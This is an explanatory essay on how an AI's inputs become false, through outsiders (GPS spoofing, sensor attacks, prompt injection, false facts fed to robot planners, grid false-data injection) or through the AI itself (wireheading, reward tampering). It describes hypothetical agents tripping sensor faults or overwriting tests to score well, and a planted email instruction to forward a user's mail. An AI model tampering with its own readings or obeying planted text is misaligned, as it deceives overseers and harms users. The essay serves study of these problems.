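# Outside Sensor Spoofing and Self-Tampering: Two Ways an AI's Inputs Become False

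## Two ways an AI's inputs can be false

An AI system that acts in the world must rely on indirect evidence about it. A warehouse robot uses camera images, a power grid controller uses meter readings, and a coding assistant uses test results and log files. When that evidence is false, the system can reason correctly and still do the wrong thing.

An AI's inputs are sometimes false because an outsider or the AI itself falsified them. Security engineers study outsiders who send machines counterfeit satellite signals or forged network messages. AI safety researchers study the possibility that an AI whose score depends on its own readings may falsify them, because that can be easier than succeeding at the task.

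An AI that drives a delivery van and knows its position only from a satellite receiver can get a false position in two ways. Somebody in a parked car could broadcast counterfeit satellite signals, so that the receiver computes the wrong position and the van stops in the wrong street. Or, without outside interference, the AI could find a fault in the receiver that makes the van appear to have arrived, and stop driving. The second case is a hypothetical from Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. In both cases, the map at the depot shows the van at the address, but the parcel has not been delivered.

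Terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores, make the difference easier to state. The *agent* is the AI that chooses what to do. Its *actions* include steering, braking, and anything else it can do, such as sending a command to the receiver. An *observation* is what the agent receives in return, here a pair of coordinates. The *reward function* is a program that turns readings into a score, such as one point when the coordinates match the address. The *world model* is the agent's internal picture of the current situation and of what each action would lead to, including what the receiver will show after the next left turn. The *overseer* is the person or system that relies on the readings to judge the agent's work, which for the van is a dispatcher watching a dot on a map.

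Everitt and colleagues distinguish the reward the designers intend from the reward the agent observes. The designers intend the agent to get a point when a van is at the address. The agent observes a point whenever the reward function outputs one, and that output depends on what the receiver put in.

### From the street to the reading

*Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world* (2023) describes two steps between the world and an agent's representation of it. An "observation process" turns the state of the world into sensor readings, and an inference process turns those readings into an internal representation. The agent builds its picture only from what came through the sensors. The *observation channel* is everything between the fact and the reading, and it has many parts even for a single satellite receiver.

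It starts in the scene, with the radio waves that arrive at the van's antenna. Counterfeit broadcasts enter here, and even a receiver that is working correctly can compute a false result from them. *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* (2025) notes that such attacks are sometimes called "in-band", because the false signal has the frequency that the sensor normally picks up. In its radar example, an attacker records the radar's pulse and plays it back with a chosen extra delay, which changes the distance that the radar computes.

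The next stage is the sensor's own hardware. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of physical attacks on sensors, divides a modern sensor into four parts: a transducer that turns a physical stimulus into an electrical signal, circuits that amplify, filter and digitise the signal, an interface that passes the result on, and a power supply. Each part can respond to stimuli its designers didn't intend it to register. For example, a microphone picks up ultrasound that people can't hear, and a suitably modulated laser beam can make it record a voice when nobody has spoken.

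The sensor's raw signal passes through the wiring and the network, then through software that turns it into a position, and finally becomes a message, such as the line "arrived 14:05" in the dispatcher's log. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) says that cryptography has mostly solved secure communication between digital interfaces, but that nothing authenticates the measurement itself or the analog connection that carries it to the first chip.

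An outsider can falsify the channel at any of these points, and in principle the agent can too. *Environmental goals*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes an AI whose task is to put one apricot on a plate. A human presses a reward button on seeing the apricot there. The AI could make fake apricots that fool the human, take control of the button, change how the button relates to the signal the AI receives, or take over the signal directly. These options follow the order of the channel, from the scene to the reading. The van's AI has similar options if its reach is wide enough. It could park beside a device that rebroadcasts signals from elsewhere, trip the fault in the receiver, overwrite the file that holds the coordinates, or write the "arrived" line itself.

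A formula from Everitt and colleagues covers both outside spoofing and self-tampering. Write *s* for the facts that matter to the task (where the van is) and *θ* for the condition of the channel (how the receiver and its surroundings turn a position into a reading). The observation is then *o* = *O*(*s*; *θ*). Driving the van changes *o* by changing *s*, while falsification changes *o* by pushing *θ* outside the range the designers had in mind. Some changes in *θ* are harmless, such as when a robot turns its head and changes how its camera relates to the room. Falsification depends on the link between the reading and the fact at issue, so a photograph placed in front of a lens falsifies the reading even though the camera correctly shows what is in front of it.

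### What the van is after

Whether the agent has any reason to push *θ* depends on its goal. An *input-directed goal* is about what the agent observes, such as the van's coordinates matching the address. A *world-directed goal* is about how things are, such as the van being at the address, and the coordinates serve only as evidence. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) draws the same distinction by pointing out that tricking your sensors into perceiving a sandwich in the room does not put one there.

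As long as driving to the address is the only way to make the coordinates match, both goals produce the same driving, and a dispatcher could watch for years without learning which one the van has. The receiver fault gives the van another way to make them match. Tripping it achieves the input-directed goal with less effort than crossing town, but does nothing for the world-directed goal and ruins the van's only evidence about its position. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues more generally that we should expect an agent to delude itself if it can when its utility depends only on its observations. If utility instead depends on the state of the environment as the agent's model estimates it, the agent needs accurate estimates to score well, and so has a reason to keep its observations accurate.

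The goal also matters when an outsider falsifies the inputs, though less decisively. Suppose counterfeit signals place the van at the address while it is still on the motorway. The van with the input-directed goal has already achieved it, and would have no reason to act on a warning. The van with the world-directed goal may be fooled just as badly at first, but it has a reason to check the coordinates against its wheel counter, if it has one, and to discard them when the two disagree.

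Designers cannot look up which goal they have produced. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, analyse an idealised agent that must work out its goal from the rewards it receives. They find that the agent can never distinguish the reward message from what the message stands for. It may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied its designers, and no observation can refute that. The van's record of past deliveries leaves the same ambiguity, because each time the van earned a point, it was at the address and its coordinates matched the address.

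### Breakdowns and loopholes

In *outside spoofing*, someone other than the AI falsifies its inputs through physical signals, network data or text. In *self-tampering*, the AI's own action makes its inputs, or the inputs to its reward, misrepresent the world. Two more familiar problems resemble these but need different treatment.

An AI's inputs can become false by accident, as when receivers drift or wear out, or tall buildings reflect satellite signals. *Cyber Attack and Machine Induced Fault Detection and Isolation Methodologies* (2020) draws the usual contrast with deliberate attacks: faults follow the laws of physics, while an intelligent adversary designs an attack, which need not resemble any natural form of decay. *Next Generation Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) calls the deliberate case the "feedback truthfulness problem", in which human adversaries stealthily forge physical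 observations. The equipment may be working properly even though the adversary makes it look faulty.

*SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a survey of resilience in machines that couple computing to physical processes, classifies every disturbance by its origin, the layer where it appears and its effect. Self-tampering does not fit naturally into this scheme. The origin can be unintentional, adversarial or "control-semantic", which means a mismatch between the machine and its model, as when a drone takes on a payload that its control settings do not allow for. The survey classifies satellite spoofing as *adversarial, sensor, value corruption*. The van that trips its own receiver fault has the same layer and effect, but none of the origins describes it, because the fault is an accident and the agent's use of it is not.

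It is an honest failure if the fault trips by itself and the van stops, but self-tampering if the agent has learned that a certain command trips the fault and sends that command because its score then rises. The coordinates look identical in both cases. The agent need not understand what it is doing. Everitt and colleagues leave open whether tampering requires advanced causal reasoning, and note that competence often comes before comprehension.

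The other problem is a badly written reward. Suppose the van earns its point for reaching the address, and the designers forgot to mention the parcel. The van drives there, collects the point and leaves with the parcel still on board. This is *specification gaming*, which DeepMind (2020) defined as behaviour that satisfies an objective as written without achieving the outcome its designers intended. The van's sensor readings were all true, so the designers have to fix the reward rather than the sensor.

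The boundary between gaming and tampering is partly a matter of judgement. In *Defining AI wireheading*, Stuart Armstrong imagines an AI with the task of raising air pressure. If it builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air, it has falsified the measurement. If it fills the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide, the pressure really has risen, which is a different problem for the designers. But the domes could grow and merge until one covers the planet, and no single step marks the change from falsifying the measurement to raising the pressure. Everitt and colleagues treat tampering with the reward function's inputs as one variety of gaming, in which a falsified input makes the function give the wrong reward.

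### Wireheading and reward hacking

Much of the literature calls self-tampering *wireheading*. The word goes back to experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954, in which rats could press a lever to stimulate electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres. They pressed it compulsively and forgot to eat. Writers on AI share this image but disagree about how much the term covers.

*Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a short reference post, keeps the word for an agent that interferes directly with the reward signal on its way into the learning algorithm. It files sensor tampering separately, as tampering with the reward function's inputs. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, apply the word to any manipulation of the measurement process. The van that trips its own receiver fault is wireheading for some of these authors and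 not for others:

| Source | What "wireheading" covers | Does it cover the van? |
|---|---|---|
| Everitt and colleagues | Tampering with the reward program or its output | No, the van tampers with an input |
| *Clarifying wireheading terminology* | Tampering with the reward signal itself | No, the van tampers with an input |
| Armstrong | Manipulating a narrow measurement channel instead of pursuing the goal | Yes |
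| Africa and Ting | Interfering with how rewards are computed or observed | Yes |

The term "wireheading" is still in use, and its meaning is still broadening. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) applies it to a learner that abandons its task for a tampering action, even though the best available strategy would be to tamper once or twice and then do the task. In this usage wireheading is a failure of learning, whereas in most of the older theory it is what an optimal agent would do.

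*Reward hacking* is a broader term and is used no more consistently. Taylor and colleagues used it in 2016 for an AI that seizes the physical mechanism dispensing its reward, which others would call wireheading. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) uses it for the exploitation of badly specified objectives, and uses "wireheading" and "reward tampering" for direct manipulation of the reward channel. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) uses the term for both flawed rewards and bugs in the learning environment, and calls the line between them fuzzy. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also includes an "environment-level" class, with rewritten tests, exploited logs and misleading camera angles. Most of that class is self-tampering in the sense used here.

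For language models, *Confusion around the term reward hacking* also distinguishes two uses of "reward hacking". Training can push a model towards high scores its developers did not intend, or a model can cheat on a task given in a prompt, for instance by overwriting the tests. Either can occur without the other, so a report of "reward hacking" does not by itself establish whether any input was false.

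We should distinguish outside spoofing from self-tampering but study them together, because a remedy for one may be useless against the other. A cryptographic signature on satellite broadcasts would keep an outsider who lacks the key from forging new ones, though not from rebroadcasting genuine signals recorded elsewhere. It would do nothing about a fault located after the signature check, where the van's own AI can reach it. A remedy for self-tampering may likewise fail against outsiders. In a remark on Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky asks what happens when an agent has learned not to interfere with its own reward button, but somebody else starts interfering with the button. He would expect better results from an agent that had learned to pursue the apricot. We therefore need to ask whether each defence works no matter who does the falsifying, or only because the falsifier is an outsider.

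## How outsiders falsify what machines sense and read

Satellite navigation is the best-documented case of outside spoofing because ships and aircraft constantly broadcast the positions their receivers compute, and researchers can search those broadcasts for positions that no ship or aircraft could have reached. Most known victims have had human crews, but the delivery van's AI would get the same false coordinates without a navigator to check them against the surroundings.

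### Counterfeit satellite signals

Each navigation satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver uses the delay of each signal to work out its distance from that satellite, and the distances to four satellites are enough to determine its position and correct its clock. The same calculation works on imitation signals. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) point out in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* that civilian GPS signals usually carry neither encryption nor authentication. The signals are also very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can easily overpower them. An attacker who broadcasts signals in the same format but with different timing can make the receiver compute a position the attacker chooses.

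Jamming is simpler than spoofing because the attacker only has to drown out the real signals. The receiver then loses its position, and the crew can see that this has happened. A spoofed receiver instead shows a false position and may give no warning.

In a crude attack, the false signals suddenly overpower the true ones and the receiver's computed position jumps by kilometres. A *carry-off* attack avoids the jump. The attacker begins with copies that match the true signals at the victim's antenna, so the computed position stays correct. The attacker then strengthens the copies until the receiver follows them instead of the satellites. Only after that does the attacker start to shift the copies' timing, which makes the computed position drift away from the true one. SecHub's *Jamming and spoofing of GPS on ships* gives this outline from a late-2025 report by INTERTANKO, an association of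 tanker owners.

Srivastava, Srivastava and Vemuri (2026) note that a slow drift in a ship's spoofed position can resemble the effect of wind or an ocean current. The helmsman or autopilot then steers to correct a drift that exists only on the screen, which takes the real ship off course. A team from the University of Texas at Austin spoofed a drone in 2012, so that it could no longer track its altitude, and in June 2013 used spoofing to make an $80 million yacht change course in the Mediterranean (NDU Press, 2024).

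To match the true signals at the victim's antenna, the attacker has to know where that antenna is and how it is moving. In *GNSS-WASP*, Tibaldo, Sathaye and colleagues designed an attack without this requirement. Several synchronised transmitters shift the computed positions of all receivers in an area while preserving the distances between those positions. A group of drones could then end up in the wrong place while still in formation, and comparing their positions would not reveal the attack.

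An attacker can also rebroadcast genuine signals. In the simplest version, an antenna picks up satellite signals at one place and a transmitter repeats them at another. A receiver that locks on to the repeated signals computes the antenna's position instead of its own, and its clock runs slightly late. The attacker doesn't have to forge anything, but has less control over the false position, because it has to be a place where someone received the signals.

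### Spoofing at sea

Passenger ships and larger cargo ships must carry a transponder that broadcasts their identity and satellite position. Raymaker and colleagues at Georgia Tech collected these broadcasts from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They predicted each ship's next position from its speed and heading, and flagged any report that was more than 5 km from the prediction, implied a speed above 60 knots, or placed the ship on land. To exclude isolated errors, they counted a ship only if at least 70% of its reports in a half-hour window were flagged.

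This strict test flagged 2,663 ships. The 367,000 in the headlines is the number of ships the team examined. Together, the flagged ships had 17,936 episodes of impossible movement, with a median duration of 40 minutes.

One ship with an impossible track may have a broken transponder, or a crew that falsifies its own reports. The team therefore looked for places where many unrelated ships went wrong at the same time, and found 31. They graded the evidence for each:

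- In 13 zones, the tracks have a distinctive pattern and outside evidence also points to spoofing. These zones are in the Black Sea, the Red Sea, the Strait of Hormuz, the seas of East Asia and off Gaza.
- In nine zones, nobody had publicly reported spoofing, but the patterns are too regular for real navigation. They include parts of the Baltic and the Gulf of Mexico, where almost 200 vessels jumped along north-south and east-west lines on 31 December 2024.
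- In the other nine, mostly on inland rivers in China and Russia, the evidence is weaker.

The first two groups make up the 22 hot spots with strong evidence of spoofing. The typical zone included ships from 30 flag states, so the crews are unlikely to have coordinated the false reports themselves. The method produced few false alarms. In 22 of the world's busiest ports, none with reported spoofing, it flagged a median of less than 0.1% of vessels. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026) uses a similar two-stage search and also finds recurring patterns in the Baltic and Black Seas and around Haifa, Murmansk and Moscow.

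These counts leave out the attacks that are hardest to notice. A displacement of less than 5 km does not trigger the deviation test, and the second stage discards anything that affects only one ship. Either rule would exclude a careful carry-off against a single tanker. The broadcasts contain only the position the receiver computed, so they cannot show where a spoofing transmitter was or who operated it. Raymaker and colleagues treat their explanations of who was spoofing, and why, as hypotheses.

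The best-known casualty is the *MSC Antonia*, a container ship that ran aground near the port of Jeddah on 10 May 2025 and stayed there for more than five weeks. In *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*, Schuler (2025) reported that a ship-tracking company had concluded that fake signals gave the crew wrong positions. According to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*, several independent analyses agreed, but the ship's operator had not publicly confirmed the cause.

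Raymaker and colleagues found the same interference in older data. Before the grounding, the *Antonia*'s reported track had jumped onto a straight line. Almost four months earlier, on 21 January 2025, the reported tracks of the bulk carrier *Charmous* and at least 11 other vessels had made the same kind of jump near Port Sudan. Those false tracks had the same latitude as the *Antonia*'s to the fifth decimal place, or about one metre. This is strong evidence that one source, or one way of operating it, produced the false tracks on both occasions. It is weaker evidence about the grounding, since the tracks do not show how far the crew relied on the false position.

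A false position matters most near land. Water depths change quickly there and large ships are slow to turn, so a small error can put a ship aground (Georgia Tech, 2026). The Strait of Hormuz is narrow and has persistent spoofing, which Raymaker and colleagues detected more than a year before the 2026 Iran war. During the war, Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens* described supertankers that appeared to circle over dry land and container ships that seemed to drift through a nuclear power plant.

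### Spoofing in the air

Aviation bodies count different things, and few of their figures isolate spoofing. For the 30 days to 25 November 2026, the European Union's aviation regulator listed 49 regions of airspace, from Ankara to Yangon, where jamming and spoofing mainly occur, and marked ten of them for spoofing (EASA, 2026). One sign it looks for is two successive positions that would require an aircraft to move at a physically impossible speed.

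*Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association IATA, reports that GPS losses rose from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. The small rise after 2024 is weak evidence about spoofing, because a spoofed receiver may never lose its signal. IATA is still developing a separate measure of spoofing. RTÉ cites a much steeper rise from another IATA report, 193% between 2023 and 2025, but that figure is for regions that include Eastern Europe and the Middle East, where interference is concentrated.

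Sweden and five neighbouring countries reported to the UN's aviation agency that Russian jamming and spoofing disrupted nearly 123,000 flights between January and April 2025, according to GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming*. In April, interference affected more than 27% of flights in the region.

The effects go beyond the map, because modern aircraft use satellite position and time in many systems. EASA lists clock shifts and false terrain warnings among the symptoms. IATA adds that receivers often take more than 30 minutes to recover from interference, so an aircraft can leave the affected area with its equipment still degraded. An attacker who causes enough false warnings can also make crews less likely to heed true ones. The president of an international pilots' federation told ABC 17 News that crews might become desensitised to the false warnings and lose trust in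 critical safety systems.

Authorities cannot always detect an attack while it is happening. GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026) attributes to spoofing the 2022 interference around Dallas that delayed more than 230 departures. GAO found that the Federal Aviation Administration still lacks real-time detection and can investigate only after someone reports an incident. EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) assumes that interference will persist for the foreseeable future.

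### Sound, light and stickers

Besides imitating the signals a sensor expects, attackers can exploit the sensor's physics or change the scene in front of it. Three older experiments show how differently these attacks work.

Drones use gyroscopes to stay level. A common type contains a tiny vibrating structure, and rotation changes how the structure moves. Sound at the right pitch can also move it, making the chip report a rotation that never happened. *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (Son et al., 2015) tested 15 models of gyroscope with sound and found that seven responded. The researchers then tried the attack on two drones with vulnerable gyroscopes, and one lost control and crashed in all 20 trials. Its flight software was working properly throughout, but the false readings made it correct for a tilt that wasn't there.

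Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and many self-driving cars use it to detect obstacles. An attacker can send their own pulses, which the sensor records as reflections from an object. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), Cao and colleagues tested this against the perception software of Baidu's Apollo driving system. Apollo identifies obstacles from groups of reflections using a learned detector, and false reflections alone were not enough to produce a false obstacle. When the team optimised the pattern of reflections against that detector, about 75% of attempts produced a false obstacle close in front of the car. The tests were on the software, so this figure doesn't account for the difficulty of aiming a laser at a moving vehicle.

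A system can draw a wrong conclusion from a camera that is working correctly. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. An image classifier then misread the sign as the researchers intended in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. The images accurately showed a stop sign with stickers on it, and the error arose in the software that labeled them.

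The three success rates are not comparable because a crashed drone is a physical outcome, while a false obstacle or a misread sign is a mistake in one component, which the rest of the vehicle may correct. All three attacks also depended on the particular target. Eight of the 15 gyroscopes did not respond to the sound, and the lidar attack worked well only after the researchers fitted it to one detector.

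### Commands hidden in text

A language model's observations are mostly text. An assistant that handles email reads messages from strangers, and a coding agent reads web pages, error reports and other people's files. An outsider who can write to any of these can affect what the agent observes without touching a sensor.

In *indirect prompt injection*, an outsider plants an instruction in material that the agent will read. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message contains an instruction to forward the others to a stranger. The assistant receives that instruction in the same stream of text as the user's request. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to a basic weakness of current language models, which do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text.

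A stranger wrote the planted sentence, but it has the effect of an instruction from the user. This false authority makes the attack a form of outside spoofing, even when every fact in the email is true.

Early measurements showed that the weakness was widespread. Syed and colleagues cite a benchmark with 1,054 test cases in which planted instructions succeeded against an agent built on GPT-4 about a quarter of the time. That model is long out of date, so its rate is weak evidence about present systems.

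### False facts without a command

An outsider can also mislead an agent without giving it a command. If a forged message says that the customer has moved to another street, the van's AI will drive to the wrong house while still following its instructions. A filter that searches for suspicious commands won't catch the message, because it has the same form as a genuine change of address.

*Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) tested this kind of attack on *embodied agents*, AI systems that act through a real or simulated body. In the systems tested, a language model is the planner. It receives the user's instruction and a written description of which objects are present, where they are, what the robot can do with them, and how the last action turned out. Other software turns the plan into movements.

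The simulated attacker could change only a few entries in that description, not the instruction, the planner, the control software or the physical scene. The attacker had to choose a goal in advance, such as getting the robot to pick up a tomato when the user had asked for bread. The false entries had to keep the normal format, refer only to objects that were there, and agree with each other.

The team tested the attack in three simulated environments, covering household tasks and work with a robot arm, and on three planners: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.6-luna and Qwen-3.6-Plus. They compared it with several other attacks, including a version that stated the same goals in planted commands. They also ran each task with harmless extra text of similar length and style, to separate the effect of false content from that of added text.

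Two success rates matter here. The first is how often the planner adopted the attacker's goal, and the second is how often the robot then achieved it. Both cover only tasks that the agent completed when nobody was attacking it, which ranged from about 25% to 70% of the total. The contrast between commands and false facts was clearest in AI2-THOR, a simulator of indoor rooms:

| Planner | Goal adopted: planted command | Goal adopted: false facts | Goal achieved: planted command | Goal achieved: false facts |
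|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 88.5% | 100% | 37.5% | 48.1% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 6.7% | 47.6% | 6.7% | 34.3% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 5.8% | 100% | 4.9% | 50.5% |

GPT-5.6-luna and Qwen-3.6-Plus almost always ignored the planted commands in this simulator, but the false facts redirected GPT-5.6-luna in nearly half of the tasks and Qwen-3.6-Plus in all of them. A planner's resistance to commands is therefore poor evidence that it can resist false information. The resistance to commands also did not carry over to the robot-arm environment, where planted commands redirected GPT-5.6-luna in 81% of tasks and Qwen-3.6-Plus in 68%.

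In a further test, the full attack redirected the planner every time. The rate fell to 12.5% when the false information no longer suited the type of entry that carried it, and to 37.5% when the false entries did not have to agree with each other. The attacker therefore needs to know how the system describes its surroundings and to keep the false entries consistent.

Physical constraints blocked about half of the attacks. Averaged over the three environments, the false facts redirected DeepSeek-V4-Pro's plans 99% of the time, but the robot achieved the attacker's goal in only 46% of tasks. With the other two planners, it did so in 46% and 48%. Some plans called for an action the robot could not perform or an object it could not reach. A blocked attack can still do harm, because the robot may abandon the user's task halfway through.

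Liu and colleagues also tried the attack on a real humanoid robot. They told it to follow a set route once and return to the start, but with the false description it left the route midway and walked towards a computer. This was a single demonstration, and they wrote the description of the room by hand because the robot did not send camera images to the planner. The success rates assume that the attacker can already get false entries into the system, and how an outsider would do that is a separate problem.

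### What the attackers have in common

Outside attackers can usually reach only part of the observation channel, so some source of evidence normally remains intact, whether or not the victim checks it. Raymaker and colleagues estimate that a transmitter on the ground can affect ships up to a maximum range of 26 to 64 km, depending on antenna height. It cannot alter a ship's radar or the depth of water under the keel. Liu and colleagues' attacker could rewrite a few entries about the room but could not move the bread itself.

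Outsiders also have to work with incomplete knowledge of the target. In *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, Huang, V B and colleagues (2026) sort attackers on robots by whether they know all, some or none of the system's internals. Full knowledge allows the most powerful attacks, but usually requires an insider or a leak. Attackers with no knowledge of the internals have to rely on trial and error, which takes time and may attract attention. Huang and colleagues consider partial knowledge, pieced together from public interfaces or reverse engineering, a realistic and dangerous middle case.

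An attacker's aims conflict with the victim's, but the attacker need not be targeting that victim. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026) states that civil aviation is not the direct target of the interference it suffers, much of which occurs when aircraft fly over or near conflict zones. Aviation Week's *Spoofing* reports that most spoofers want to misdirect military aircraft and drones. The reported positions of dozens of ships off Gaza suddenly jumped to an airport in Jordan. No sailor would believe that position, which suggests that the signals were meant for something in the air.

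The deception harms even these bystanders. A ship's crew wants to know where the ship is, and will use a second instrument or report a fault if that helps. Security engineers can normally count on this cooperation because the victim of an outside attack benefits from exposing it.

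## False data that passes the consistency check

A victim with several sensors can check the readings against each other. Power grid operators do this every few minutes, because all meters are slightly inaccurate and some may be broken. Their statistical check works well against broken meters, but Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) proved in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that it misses a large class of an attacker's false readings.

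### How a control centre checks its meters

The lines of a power grid meet at *buses*, junctions that connect them to generators and customers. Meters report how much power flows along each line and how much enters or leaves the grid at each bus. The control centre uses these readings to calculate the grid's *state*, the voltages at all the buses, in a process called *state estimation*. Operators use the result to judge, for example, whether the grid would survive the loss of a generator.

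Engineers often use a simplified, linear model of the grid:

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

Here *z* is the list of *m* readings, *x* is the list of *n* state variables, and *e* contains the meters' small random errors. *H* is a table of numbers with one row per meter, whose entries show how the state variables affect that meter's reading. The layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines determine *H*.

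A grid normally has more meters than state variables, so no state fits all the slightly inaccurate readings exactly. The control centre therefore chooses the estimate *x̂* whose predicted readings, *Hx̂*, come closest to the ones it received. "Closest" means the smallest sum of squared differences, with more weight on the more accurate meters. If *W* is the table of weights, the solution is

*x̂* = (*HᵀWH*)⁻¹*HᵀWz*

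The *residual*, *z* − *Hx̂*, is the gap that remains. A broken meter's reading is usually inconsistent with the others, which makes the residual larger. The control centre therefore raises an alarm when the residual's length exceeds a threshold *τ*. Working meters also leave a small residual. The square of its length, scaled by the meters' accuracy, follows a chi-squared distribution with *m* − *n* degrees of freedom, so engineers can choose a threshold that gives false alarms only, say, 5% of the time. After an alarm, the software typically removes the reading that fits worst and repeats the calculation.

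### Errors that leave the residual unchanged

Suppose a system has two state variables, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and three equally accurate meters. The meters measure *x*₁, *x*₂ and their sum, so the rows of *H* are (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). The true state is (2,3), and for simplicity the meters have no random error.

| What the attacker does | Readings | Estimate | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (2, 3, 5) | (2, 3) | 0 |
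| Adds 1 to the first reading | (3, 3, 5) | (8/3, 8/3) | 0.58 |
| Adds 1 to the first and third readings | (3, 3, 6) | (3, 3) | 0 |

When only the first reading is false, the estimate is wrong, but the nonzero residual reveals an error. It doesn't reveal which reading is false, because all three differ from their predicted values by the same amount, 1/3. When the first and third readings are both false, all three readings match what accurate meters would show if the true state were (3,3), so the residual is zero even though the estimate is wrong by a full unit.

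Liu, Ning and Reiter's theorem generalises the last row. If the attacker adds an error *f* = *Hc* to the readings, where *c* is any shift in the state, the estimate moves by *c* and the residual does not change. In the example, *c* is (1,0) and *f* is (1,0,1).

The proof takes two steps. The new estimate is (*HᵀWH*)⁻¹*HᵀW*(*z* + *Hc*), which equals *x̂* + *c* because the factors in front of *c* cancel. The new residual is then

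(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

which is the old residual. Every component stays the same as well as the overall length, so any test that uses only the residual gives the same result as before the attack. Nothing in the proof limits the size of *c*.

### How many meters an attacker needs

A state variable usually affects several readings, so the attacker has to change several meters together. Liu, Ning and Reiter counted how many in simulations of five standard test grids with 9 to 300 buses. The largest grid has 1,122 meters and 299 state variables.

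Four meters were enough in every grid if the attacker could choose which ones to compromise and would accept any undetected error. Most buses have only a few neighbours, so some state variables affect very few readings. Introducing a specific error into one particular variable, without changing the others, usually took no more than 10 meters. In the 300-bus grid it always took fewer than 40, and specific errors in ten variables at once took between 55 and 140.

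Attackers who cannot choose their meters do much worse. With a random 30% of the meters, they could construct an undetected error about 60% of the time in the 300-bus grid and about 10% of the time in the 118-bus grid. Liu, Ning and Reiter also proved that any *m* − *n* + 1 meters are enough, which comes to 824 in the 300-bus grid, compared with 4 if the attacker can choose them. Finding four suitable meters took only about a tenth of a second on an ordinary PC of the time.

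The attacker must know *H* and be able to change the chosen readings, at the meters or before they enter the calculation. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in an extended version of their article, stress that this is difficult. Many of the meters are in guarded substations. *H* changes frequently as operators disconnect equipment for maintenance or lose it to faults, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Experienced staff may also notice a problem even if the software raises no alarm. The simulations assume that the attacker knows *H* and can change the chosen readings, and they include no human operators.

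### Attacking without the grid model

Keeping *H* secret gives less protection than it seemed to. Kim, Tong and Thomas (2014) showed in *Subspace Methods for Data Attack on State Estimation* that an attacker needs to know only the set of all error-free readings that the grid could produce. In the small example, this set contains every triple whose first two numbers add up to the third. An attacker who recorded enough readings could discover that pattern without knowing what the meters measure. Any error that follows the pattern leaves the residual unchanged, but without *H* the attacker doesn't know exactly how it will change the estimate.

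Kim and colleagues also found a way to exploit the removal of bad readings. The attacker deliberately triggers the alarm with errors that make genuine readings appear to fit worst. The software then discards the genuine readings and keeps false ones, and the remaining data look consistent.

Learning the pattern takes time. *Data-Driven False Data Injection Attacks Against Power Grids* (2020) reports that a standard method works well when the attacker has about ten times as many snapshots of the grid as there are meters. In the paper's example, collecting that many would take roughly 80 hours under optimistic assumptions. The paper also presents a method for attackers with less data.

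The theorem also assumes a linear grid, but real power flows depend on products and sines of the state variables. The accurate model is *z* = *h*(*x*) + *e*, where *h* is nonlinear, and an error designed for the linear model generally changes the residual under the nonlinear one. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) treats this as an advantage for the operator that disappears if the attacker knows the estimated state, because the attacker can then add *f* = *h*(*x̂* + *c*) − *h*(*x̂*), the nonlinear counterpart of *Hc*.

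Du, Pierrou and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted False Data Injection Attacks Against AC State Estimation Without Network Parameters*, built such an error without knowing the electrical properties of any line. Their simulated attacker recorded five minutes of data from precise meters around one bus in a 39-bus grid and worked out the missing properties from how the voltages fluctuated. The attack made the voltage at that bus appear 20% lower than it was. The false readings passed the residual test 94.8% of the time, at a threshold that genuine readings passed 95% of the time. But in a separate test, the pass rate fell from about 92% to 31% as the error in the attacker's own data rose from 0.2% to 2%.

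*Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) explains these results geometrically. If we treat each possible set of readings as a point in space, the sets that obey the laws of power flow form a curved surface. The residual measures how far the received readings are from this surface, so a detector that uses only the residual cannot distinguish true readings from false ones that also lie on the surface.

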